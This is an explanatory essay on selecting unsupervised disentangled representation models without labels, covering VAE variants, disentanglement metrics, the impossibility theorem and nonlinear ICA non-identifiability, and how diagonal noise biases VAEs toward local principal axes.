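# Inductive biases, supervision and the problem of selecting representation-learning models without labels

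## Representations, factors of variation and how models are scored

Representation learning is machine learning that turns raw data into a form other programs can use more easily. An encoder, usually a neural network, computes a short vector of numbers from an image, and that vector is the image's representation. Later programs, such as a classifier or a robot controller, work from the vector instead of the pixels. Encoders can learn from labelled images, but labelling takes human time, and Kim and Mnih observed in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) that labellers can be inconsistent or miss properties that are hard for people to spot. Many researchers therefore train encoders on images alone.

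Suppose someone has trained 300 encoders on the same unlabelled images and has to keep one. This is a realistic number. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained 300 models for each method on each data set, using six settings of the method and 50 random seeds per setting. A random seed is a number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order in which it goes through the data. The 300 encoders will have learned different representations, some much more clearly organised than others. Choosing which one to keep is called model selection, and nobody has yet found a dependable way to do it without labels.

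*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is an artificial dataset of images, each 64 pixels square, that show a single white shape on a black background. Five properties vary: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its size (6 values), its rotation (40 values), and its horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). The files also list colour, but it is always white. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Properties like these, which vary across the data and help to generate it, are called factors of variation.

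Suppose an encoder outputs ten numbers per picture. The representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate or group of coordinates, so that, for example, one number changes only with horizontal position and another only with size. If moving the shape to the right changes all ten numbers, and so does enlarging it, the representation is entangled, though it may hold just as much information. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, and Kim and Mnih concede that theirs, one coordinate per factor, is simplistic because it does not allow for correlated or nested factors.

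Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can never rule out an entangled representation that fits the data just as well as a disentangled one. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to favour the disentangled one. An inductive bias is anything in the architecture, loss, optimiser or assumptions that makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well.

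### The variational autoencoder

Most models in this literature build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE combines an encoder with a decoder, a second network that is trained alongside it to rebuild the picture from the code.

For each picture, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code, which together define a distribution over possible codes. The VAE draws one code from this distribution by computing z = μ + σε for each coordinate, where ε is new noise from a standard normal distribution. This keeps the randomness outside the network, so training can adjust μ and σ by gradient descent. For black-and-white pictures, the decoder takes z and outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

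The loss for one picture has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The reconstruction error is small when the decoder gives high probability to the actual pixels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the cloud for this picture with a prior that is the same for all pictures, a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. The sum runs over the coordinates j. In the original VAE the weight β is 1, and minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the data.

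A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture adds nothing to the KL term, but it sends the decoder only noise. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 specifies a value quite precisely and adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes the VAE for transmitting information. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each coordinate as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper limit on the information that can pass through all of them together. The model will use that capacity only where it improves the reconstructed picture.

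After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means μ as the representation, but the means do not necessarily have the properties that penalties on the noisy codes encourage.

### Six regularised variants

Six modifications of this loss became the standard methods. Each adds or strengthens a regulariser, a part of the loss meant to encourage disentanglement, and leaves the user to set its strength.

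In *β-VAE* (2017), Higgins, Matthey and colleagues raise β above 1, which increases the penalty on every nat. At β = 4, the penalty for the precise coordinate above would be about 15. In an example from Burgess and colleagues, which uses pictures of a blob that varies only in horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. Raising β usually makes the reconstruction blurrier.

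Burgess and colleagues proposed AnnealedVAE in the same paper. It replaces β × KL with γ × |KL − C| and raises the target C during training, so the code's capacity starts near zero and grows gradually.

FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE loss. Total correlation measures how statistically dependent the coordinates are on one another across the whole data set. To estimate it, they train an extra network to distinguish real codes from codes whose coordinates have been shuffled between pictures. They use a separate penalty because a high β also penalizes the code for carrying information about the picture, a penalty they considered unnecessary.

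β-TCVAE penalises the same total correlation but estimates it from each batch of training data, with no extra network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, arrived at it by splitting the average KL term into three pieces: the information the code carries about which picture it came from, the total correlation, and the distance of each coordinate on its own from the prior. Their β multiplies only the total correlation.

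*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced the last two, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. DIP-VAE-I penalises the difference between the covariance matrix of the encoder's means and the identity matrix, which pushes the means to be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. DIP-VAE-II applies the same penalty to the covariance matrix of the sampled codes z.

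Except for AnnealedVAE, which works only through capacity, these penalties encourage coordinates to be independent or at least uncorrelated. But a low penalty is weak evidence that a model has disentangled the factors. Kim and Mnih point out that a code that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero, and Higgins and colleagues note that older linear techniques such as principal component analysis also produce independent coordinates, which generally don't match the factors.

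### Disentanglement scores

A disentanglement score is a number computed by comparing a model's code with the true factors of variation. Some scores require pictures in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary, and others require a table of each picture's factor values. Both kinds require someone to know the factors already, which is why the field relies heavily on computer-rendered pictures.

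Besides dSprites, the best-known dataset is Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018). It contains 480,000 rendered colour pictures of an object in a room, again one for every combination of ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen orientations. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used both datasets along with Cars3D (cars), SmallNORB (toys) and MPI3D, which includes photographs of a real robotic arm. They also made three harder versions of dSprites: one with randomly coloured shapes, one with a noisy background, and one with backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*.

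Higgins and colleagues proposed an early score along with the β-VAE. They take pairs of pictures that share one factor, say size, and differ at random in the rest. They average the absolute differences between the codes and train a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from that average. The score is the classifier's accuracy. Kim and Mnih showed that if a code captures all the factors but one, the classifier can still identify the missing factor by elimination. They give an example of a β-VAE that does not capture rotation but scores 100%. Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, holds one factor fixed across a batch of pictures and finds the coordinate that varies least relative to its normal spread. The score is the accuracy of a majority vote that predicts the fixed factor from that coordinate alone.

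The Mutual Information Gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, involves no classifier. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing a coordinate reduces the uncertainty about a factor. The total uncertainty about the factor is its entropy H. For each factor k, let I₁(k) be the mutual information of the most informative coordinate and I₂(k) that of the runner-up. With K factors,

MIG = (1/K) × Σₖ (I₁(k) − I₂(k)) / H(k)

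The shape factor in 3D Shapes, for example, has four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the most informative coordinate carries 1.5 bits about shape and the next carries 0.3, the factor's score is (1.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. If the top two coordinates instead carry 0.8 and 0.7 bits, the score is (0.8 − 0.7) / 2 = 0.05, even though a program reading both coordinates might recover the shape about as well as before. The model's MIG is the average of these scores over all the factors and lies between 0 and 1.

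Dividing by the entropy puts factors with different entropies on one scale. In dSprites, horizontal position has 32 values, or 5 bits, while size has about 2.6 bits, so position would dominate the average without the division. Using the gap, rather than only the best coordinate's information, penalizes "rotated" codes, in which every coordinate carries a fair amount of information about several factors. It also penalizes codes that store the same factor in two coordinates.

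This last property can be harsh on cyclic factors. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, argue that a cyclic factor, such as the direction an object faces, does not fit on one coordinate with a normal prior. They found codes that spread such a factor over several coordinates, some resembling a sine or a cosine. If two coordinates shared a factor that way, each would carry about the same amount of information about it, and MIG would give that factor a score close to zero, even if neither coordinate encoded anything else.

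Eastwood and Williams's measure, DCI Disentanglement, penalizes this case less. It trains a model to predict every factor from the whole code, measures how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction, and rates a coordinate 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Splitting a factor over several coordinates lowers completeness, which Eastwood and Williams report separately. SAP and Modularity are also common. SAP, from Kumar and colleagues, resembles MIG but uses the gap in how well single coordinates predict a factor. Modularity checks whether each coordinate shares information with at most one factor.

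Even when the true factors are known, a score depends on how it is computed. On rendered teapots, Eastwood and Williams gave an ordinary VAE a disentanglement score of 0.67 and a β-VAE 0.66 when the predictor was a linear regression. With random forests, the order reversed, and the scores were 0.86 and 0.90. Chen and colleagues defined MIG on the noisy codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues compute it on the means, after sorting each coordinate into 20 bins. Different metrics also do not always agree.

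Most image collections are not labelled with their factors of variation. For photographs of celebrities and pictures of chairs, Kim and Mnih could only inspect traversals, in which they changed one coordinate of the representation at a time, decoded the result and looked at how the image changed. They considered this too slow and too subjective for comparing methods, and described a reliable score that doesn't require the true factors as an important goal for later research.

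### The three choices in model selection

"Model selection" covers three choices: which method to use, which hyperparameters to train it with (above all the regularisation strength), and which training run to keep.

Kim and Mnih's results on dSprites show why it helps to separate choosing a method from choosing a trained model. On the FactorVAE score, averaged over ten seeds, FactorVAE did best at γ = 40, with about 0.82, and β-VAE did best at β = 4, with about 0.73. FactorVAE was the better method by this measure, but the best single β-VAE run reached 0.814, nearly level with the average FactorVAE run at its best setting. The best single FactorVAE run, at 0.889, came from γ = 35 rather than 40. Somebody who chose FactorVAE and kept a run at random could easily end up with a worse model than somebody who chose β-VAE and kept its best run, though finding that run required the true factors.

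The regularisation strength is also hard to choose, because a value that works well on one data set may work badly on another. Higgins and colleagues used β = 250 for celebrity photographs, 20 for rendered faces and 5 for chairs. They say that β cannot be estimated directly and must be set either with their score, which requires labels, or by looking at the pictures. Eastwood and Williams, in their work on measuring disentanglement objectively, chose β = 6 by weighing picture quality against how disentangled the results looked. Researchers still tune the strength for each data set. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) includes DIP-VAE-I as a baseline, with one of its two penalty weights ranging from 0.1 to 10 depending on the data.

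Model selection is fairly simple in supervised learning. Suppose the task is to name the shape in a picture. The researcher sets aside some labelled pictures before training, measures every model's accuracy on them and keeps the most accurate model. Training six methods at six strengths with 50 seeds produces 1,800 models, and the researcher can choose the method, hyperparameters and run together by sorting them all by accuracy. This works because accuracy is comparable across models and estimates what the researcher cares about.

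The losses of unsupervised models have neither property. FactorVAE and DIP-VAE losses contain different terms, so comparing them is meaningless, as is comparing the loss of a β-VAE at β = 16 with that of one at β = 1. Reconstruction error is the same quantity for every model, but it tends to be lowest under the weakest regularisation. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues call the likelihood of the data a poor measure of disentangling. Losses are comparable between two seeds of one method at the same setting, but a lower loss means only a better trade-off between reconstruction and penalty. The run with the lower loss may still mix position and size in the same coordinates.

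## Why the data alone do not determine the representation

If the loss is a poor guide to which run to keep, then for arbitrary data, neither a more sophisticated calculation on the same images nor the same calculation on many more images will help. The difficulty arises even with pictures of a single white dot.

Suppose two programs make pictures of a dot, each by drawing two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The "straight" program uses the numbers as the dot's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, while the "diagonal" program uses them as distances along the two diagonals. Both programs scatter their dots in the same round cloud, so nobody could tell from any number of pictures which program had made them. An encoder that outputs the dot's horizontal and vertical position is disentangled if the straight program made the pictures, but entangled if the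 diagonal program did, because a change in either true factor then moves the dot diagonally and changes both outputs.

### The theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that this happens with any set of independent, continuous factors. Write z for the list of d factors behind a picture. Suppose that d > 1 and that z has a density of the form

p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d)

Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, such that

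∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u, and

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u.

The product form means that the factors are independent, so knowing an object's size, for instance, gives no information about its colour. The condition d > 1 is needed because a single factor would have nothing to mix with. Because f is one-to-one, anyone who knew f could convert z into f(z) and back, so the two contain the same information. The condition on the derivatives makes z and f(z) completely entangled, meaning that a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z). The last line means that z and f(z) have the same distribution, so the coordinates of f(z) are also independent of one another.

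The theorem requires a density, which only continuous quantities have, so it does not strictly cover dSprites, whose factors take discrete values. The same problem still arises there, because every combination of values is equally common and reshuffling the combinations leaves their distribution unchanged.

### Building the entangling map

For two standard normal factors, a rotation by 45 degrees is enough:

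f(z₁, z₂) = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2)

Rotating the plane by 45 degrees sends (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) to about (−0.71, 0.71). All four derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones are about 0.71 or −0.71, so none is zero. The density of two independent standard normal numbers depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre. Rotation does not change this distance, so the distribution stays the same.

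Any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees also works. A quarter turn only swaps the two factors and flips the sign of one, which leaves a disentangled representation disentangled. For more than two factors, the proof uses a reflection whose matrix contains no zeros. With ten factors, one such matrix has 0.8 on its diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else. Raising one factor by 1 then raises the matching coordinate by 0.8 and lowers each of the other nine by 0.2.

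Factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 need an extra step. They fill a square, and a square turned by 45 degrees no longer covers the same area, so a plain rotation would change the distribution. The proof goes by way of the normal distribution instead. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal number is below a. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a uniform number gives a standard normal one, and applying Φ converts it back. For the point (0.84, 0.50), the steps are:

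1. Φ⁻¹ gives about (1, 0).
2. The rotation gives about (0.71, 0.71).
3. Φ gives about (0.76, 0.76).

The function f leaves the point (0.50, 0.50) unchanged. So when the first factor falls from 0.84 to 0.50 and the second stays at 0.50, both coordinates of f(z) fall from 0.76 to 0.50. But f(z) still fills the square exactly as evenly as z does.

For factors with other distributions, the construction begins by making each one uniform, with the help of its own cumulative distribution function Fᵢ. The complete map is

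f = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ A ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F

read from right to left, where A is the rotation or reflection.

Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, though they expected something similar to hold for dependent ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same problem arises with dependent factors. For any list of continuous factors, some transformation g turns them into independent normal ones. Applying g, then a rotation, then g⁻¹ gives factors with the original distribution, including its dependences, but different values.

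### The same pictures from different factors

Let p(x | z) describe how factors become a picture x, possibly with some randomness. Now imagine another world in which the true factors are ẑ = f(z), and in which the process that makes the pictures first undoes f and then continues as before. Its rule is q(x | ẑ) = p(x | f⁻¹(ẑ)). Since ẑ and z have the same distribution,

∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz = ∫ q(x | ẑ) p(ẑ) dẑ

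The two worlds produce each picture with the same probability, but the factors behind it are z in one world and ẑ in the other. A neural decoder can easily represent either world because, as Khemakhem and colleagues point out, the network's first operation can undo the rotation. An encoder that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is completely entangled with respect to ẑ. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, concludes that no model can be disentangled with respect to all the generative models that fit the data.

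The data alone do not determine the representation when the model is not identifiable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions of observations. In one of its examples, a simulated coin toss draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so μ = 1 with σ = 2 and μ = 2 with σ = 4 both give heads about 69% of the time, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. In practice, researchers relax the definition to ignore harmless differences, such as the order of the factors or the units of each one. Identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method that fits it, so a better training algorithm cannot make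 a model identifiable.

### Linear and nonlinear mixtures

Statisticians knew most of this long before VAEs existed. It comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from recordings that mix them. The standard example is a party where several microphones each pick up several voices.

If the mixing is linear, the sources can usually be recovered. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give the classical condition that, with at least as many recordings as sources, the mixing is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Only the order and scales of the sources then remain unknown.

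To see why the Gaussian case is special, suppose two independent sources are uniform between −1 and 1, and the recordings are those sources rotated by 45 degrees. A plot of one recording against the other fills a diamond. The recordings are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is near its maximum of 1.41, the other has to be near 0. Rotating the diamond until the dependence disappears turns it back into a square and recovers the sources. Two Gaussian sources form a round cloud that looks the same at every angle, so the rotation can't be determined from the recordings. Hyvärinen and colleagues offer another intuition, based on the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings are the original sources.

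This does not contradict the theorem, which also covers uniform factors. The map that entangles uniform factors bends the square, and a linear mixture cannot do that. Once the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, recovery fails for non-Gaussian sources too. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ in more than order and scale. Their 1999 journal paper became the standard reference.

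The idea behind it goes back to a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. For any two variables x₁ and x₂, define

g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

People's heights and weights are related, but they can be turned into two independent numbers by keeping each person's height and replacing the weight with its percentile among people of the same height. Tall people are as likely as short people to be in the heaviest tenth for their height, so this percentile is independent of height. One could equally well keep the weight and replace the height with its percentile among people of the same weight, which gives a different pair of independent components from the same data. Starting from some other function of height and weight would give yet another pair. With more variables, each new variable becomes a percentile given all the earlier ones, as *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone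 Problem* (2019) explains in its review of the proof.

For images, the construction allows the brightness of any single pixel to count as one of the independent components, which is absurd. Knowing that the true sources are non-Gaussian no longer helps, because a further transformation can give each component any distribution.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction, and Locatello and colleagues themselves wrote that their conclusion was perhaps unsurprising. But their version fits the VAE setting better. Locatello notes that it allows randomness in how factors become pictures and does not require pictures and factors to have the same number of dimensions. It also shows that the alternative factors are completely entangled with the original ones, whereas the older result shows only that alternative solutions exist. The older result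 is still the usual starting point in ICA, for example in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026).

### What this means for choosing a model

Suppose again that a researcher has 300 trained encoders and no labels, and that the pictures show the white dot. One encoder outputs the dot's horizontal and vertical position, and another outputs its position along the two diagonals. A label-free selection rule takes the pictures and the encoders and returns one encoder. It should return the first if the straight program made the pictures, and the second if the diagonal program did. But both programs could produce identical pictures, and training on those pictures could produce identical encoders. The rule would then make the same choice in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

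A rule that chooses at random does no better. If it picks the horizontal-and-vertical encoder with probability 0.7, it picks the diagonal one with probability at most 0.3, so it succeeds at most 30% of the time when the diagonal program made the pictures. No rule can guarantee a success rate above 50% in both cases. With three candidate encoders whose outputs differ by rotations of 30 degrees, any of which could be right, no rule can guarantee more than a third.

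A label-free selection rule could compare losses, test whether the coordinates are independent, check which runs agree across random seeds, or run another network on the codes. Whatever it computes, it uses only the pictures and the encoders. Selection is therefore the last step of an unsupervised method, and the theorem applies to the method as a whole.

A label-free rule can therefore succeed only if it includes a true assumption about the world. "Prefer horizontal and vertical axes" is a good rule for pictures from the straight program. Someone who looks at traversals and picks the encoder that seems most natural similarly assumes that the true factors are the ones people find natural. With labels, the rule would receive different inputs for the two programs, because their tables of true factor values differ.

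### Why likelihood does not break the tie

Researchers usually compare two probabilistic models by checking which one gives the observed data a higher probability. This comparison cannot distinguish the two worlds, because they have the same distribution of pictures and therefore assign the same probability to every training set and every test set. Khemakhem and colleagues conclude more generally, for VAEs, that a good fit to the data shows the model's distribution over pictures is right but does not guarantee that its distribution over codes is.

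Even infinitely many pictures would not help an unsupervised learner choose between the representations z and f(z). Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of labelled examples grows. Penalising dependence between coordinates, as FactorVAE does, does not help either, because z and f(z) both have independent coordinates and a total correlation of zero.

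A VAE's loss only bounds the likelihood, so it can differ between two models with equal likelihoods. Training can therefore favour one of them, but this is a bias of the VAE and may not suit the data.

In some other kinds of model, the likelihood does determine the representation, at least in theory. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study a family that includes image classifiers and language models that predict the next word. These models compute a vector for the input, compare it with a vector for each possible output, and turn the comparisons into probabilities. Under a mild condition, if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their input vectors differ only by an invertible linear transformation.

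Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only very close. They start from one model and build another by exchanging the output vectors among the classes and moving each class's cluster of input vectors along with its output vector. Then they lengthen the output vectors in both models. Both models now assign almost all the probability to the same answers, so the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero, but the input vectors stay where they are and no linear transformation relates the two models' input vectors. Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and found some that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. None of these models is a VAE, but two training runs never match the data exactly, so even with an identifiability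 theorem, a good fit is not strong evidence for a particular representation.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem matters to people who want each coordinate of the code to represent one thing. Because f is one-to-one, f(z) contains the same information as z for a program that reads the whole code, and if f is a rotation, even a linear classifier can undo it. Someone who wants only an accurate classifier for the dot's position can therefore use the diagonal encoder just as well.

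The alternative world for the dot is natural, since diagonals are as good a pair of axes as any, but one might also object that alternatives for size and colour seem contrived. One "true" factor would have to make an object larger and redder, and another would make it smaller and redder. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) make this objection precise in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. In the general construction, the alternative picture-making process has the factors' distribution functions built into it, as the formula for f shows, so it would have to be fine-tuned to how often each factor value occurs. Gresele and colleagues argue that real causal processes are not fine-tuned in this way.

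This is a good reason to doubt most of the alternative worlds. But it is an assumption about the world, so it supports the theorem's main lesson, and it is hard to turn into a working criterion. Gresele and colleagues tested an existing formal criterion for fine-tuning and found that it does not exclude the false solutions, because it is always satisfied when the sources are uniform, and Darmois's construction always produces uniform sources.

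Narrower assumptions can restore identifiability. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) recounts Hyvärinen and Pajunen's proof that the solution is unique up to a rotation if there are two sources and the mixing preserves angles. Later researchers have obtained guarantees by restricting the mixing in other ways, or by using an extra observation that comes with each picture, such as the time it was taken.

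The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, so it shows that no method works for every possible data set, but it does not rule out success on a particular one. In their best FactorVAE run, Kim and Mnih came close to separating the factors of dSprites without using labels in training. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a learner can exploit, and they conclude that success requires biases in both the model and the data. The model's bias makes training settle on a particular set of solutions, and the data need matching structure for those solutions to be the true ones. A learner that always settles on horizontal and vertical axes has a strong bias, but it will be wrong every time on pictures from the diagonal program.

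## How the loss and the data set together pick a representation in variational autoencoders

The β-VAE has a strong bias towards particular axes, although its objective seems to treat all axes alike. The prior is rotationally symmetric, and the decoder can undo any rotation of the codes. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) proves that with such a prior, neither the likelihood of the data nor the lower bound that VAEs maximise depends on the rotation. If nothing else affected the rotation, a trained β-VAE's codes would end up at an arbitrary angle and their coordinates would almost always mix the factors, but in practice the coordinates often line up with the factors quite well.

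The proof assumes that the encoder can rotate its noise together with the codes, but the usual encoder cannot. It draws the noise for each coordinate separately, so the covariance matrix of the noise is diagonal. With two coordinates, the possible codes for one picture form an elliptical cloud that can be wide or narrow along each coordinate but cannot tilt. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers adopted this restriction for computational convenience, hence the "by accident" in their title.

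### How the noise selects the axes

Early in training, a VAE's coordinates fall into two groups. Passive coordinates have μ near 0 and σ near 1 for every picture, and the decoder ignores them. Active coordinates have σ far below 1. Rolínek and colleagues call this the polarised regime. It simplifies the KL term, because passive coordinates add almost nothing to it, and for an active coordinate σ² is tiny next to −log σ². Summed over the active coordinates, what remains is

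KL ≈ ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

On all five data sets tested, this approximation stayed within 3% of the exact KL term for at least the last 90% of training.

Rotating the codes does not change the sum of the μⱼ². The rest of the penalty depends only on the sum of the log σⱼ², which is the logarithm of the product of the noise variances. A given penalty therefore fixes this product, so the encoder can make one coordinate more precise only by making another noisier.

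The noise also makes the reconstruction worse, by an amount that depends on the decoder's Jacobian, J. This is a table with one column per coordinate, listing how fast each pixel changes as that coordinate changes. If the noise is small, it adds about

Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ²

to the squared reconstruction error, where ‖cⱼ‖ is the length of column j.

Take a linear decoder with two coordinates and singular values 3 and 1. A step of length 1 in the most sensitive direction of the code changes the picture by 3, and a step at right angles to it changes the picture by 1. Fix the product of the two noise variances at 1. If the sensitive direction lies along the first coordinate, the noise adds an error of

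9σ₁² + σ₂²

The smallest possible value is 6, at σ₁² = 1/3 and σ₂² = 3. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, both columns have squared length (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The noise then adds 5σ₁² + 5σ₂², which is at least 10. A 30-degree rotation gives about 9.2. (A variance of 3 is too large for the polarised regime, but a smaller product only rescales the comparison. With a product of 0.0001, the errors are 0.06 and 0.10.)

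The aligned code does better because noise in one direction changes the picture much less than noise in the other. An ellipse that cannot tilt can be wide in the first direction and narrow in the second only if both directions lie along the coordinate axes. An encoder with a full covariance matrix could tilt the ellipse and reach 6 at every angle.

In this example, the smallest error is twice the product of the column lengths, which is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 for the aligned code and 2 × √5 × √5 = 10 for the rotated one. The two columns span a parallelogram whose area is 3 at every rotation, and for a given area the product of the side lengths is smallest when the sides meet at right angles. The loss therefore favours a decoder with orthogonal columns, in which the pixel changes caused by varying one coordinate are uncorrelated with those caused by varying another.

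Rolínek and colleagues extended this to nonlinear decoders. They analysed a simplified training problem in which each picture has its own rotation and noise levels. They proved that every local minimum of this problem is also a global one, and that at each minimum the decoder's Jacobian has orthogonal columns at every picture. A real network uses the same weights for all pictures, so the theorem shows that the loss favours orthogonal columns, but training may not fully reach them.

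Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, works from an exact identity. When the loss is at its minimum over all Gaussian noise clouds, the covariance Σₓ of the noise for picture x satisfies

Σₓ⁻¹ = I + (1/βv) × E[JᵀJ − C]

Here v is the variance that the decoder assumes for each pixel, C contains the decoder's second derivatives weighted by the reconstruction errors, and E is an average over the noise cloud. JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the columns of J are orthogonal. Requiring Σₓ to be diagonal pushes the right-hand side towards being diagonal too, but only on average over the cloud, and only for JᵀJ and C combined. Allen suggests that these two limitations may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. Based on the identity, β may also play a role, because a higher β widens the clouds. The push towards a diagonal matrix then acts on more of the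 code space, and neighbouring clouds overlap more.

Experiments that removed the restriction to diagonal covariance support this account. On dSprites, Rolínek and colleagues' β-VAE scored 0.33 on a variant of MIG. The same model with a full covariance matrix scored 0.12, about the same as an ordinary autoencoder without noise (0.09). Their measure of distance from orthogonality was 0.76 for the β-VAE, 1.73 with the full matrix and 1.86 for a random decoder. In Allen's runs on dSprites, MIG generally rose with β when the noise covariance was diagonal and showed no clear trend when it was not.

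### The link to principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a data set varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A VAE whose decoder has orthogonal columns is not necessarily equivalent to PCA. Suppose the data have variance 9 in one direction and 1 in another. The decoder's two columns could lie along the diagonals between these directions. They would be orthogonal, but the two coordinates of the code would be correlated.

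*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) closed this gap for linear VAEs. Its theorem holds the reconstructions fixed and gives each active coordinate a variance of 1 across the data set, which the KL term favours. Under these conditions, the noise adds the least error when the decoder's columns point along the principal components of the data. The arithmetic is the same as above, with an error of 6 along the principal components and 10 along the diagonals.

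A nonlinear VAE responds to local variation, because the noise around each code covers only a small region. Zietlow and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud of points that is stretched in one direction overall but consists of small clusters whose axes lie at a different angle. A linear VAE aligned its code with the overall stretch, as PCA would, while a nonlinear VAE aligned its code with the axes of the clusters.

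The prior may contribute as well. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) attributes disentanglement in VAEs to the combination of diagonal noise, which makes the latent coordinates have orthogonal effects near each image, and the factorised prior, which encourages the coordinates to be independent across the data set.

None of this refers to the true factors. A β-VAE disentangles if changing each factor happens to alter the picture along a local principal component. In dSprites, the factors at least differ in how strongly they affect the pixels. Michlo, Klein and James (2022) averaged the squared pixel differences between pictures that differ in a single factor in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*. The averages were 0.058 for horizontal position, 0.057 for vertical position, 0.025 for size, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for rotation.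 Burgess and colleagues had observed β-VAEs learning the factors in the same order.

### When the random seed decides

If both singular values are 2, the noise adds 4σ₁² + 4σ₂², which has a minimum of 8 at every rotation. The loss then doesn't favor any pair of axes, so the outcome depends on where training starts.

Rolínek and colleagues deliberately chose data with the same variance in every direction, which gives neither PCA nor a linear β-VAE a preferred set of axes. They drew points uniformly from a square, placed the square in three-dimensional space and trained a linear β-VAE on the result. The two factors were the positions along the sides. Four restarts gave four codes at different, arbitrary angles. The disentanglement score averaged 0.51 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they stretched one side by 20%, the average rose to 0.76, and at 50% it reached 0.98, with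 a standard deviation of 0.06.

The two factors were independent and uniform in all three versions, and independent component analysis could have recovered them each time, but the β-VAE could do so only when their variances differed. The white dot has the same problem as the square. If the dot is round, a small step in any direction changes the pixels by the same amount, so this bias favors neither the straight program nor the diagonal one.

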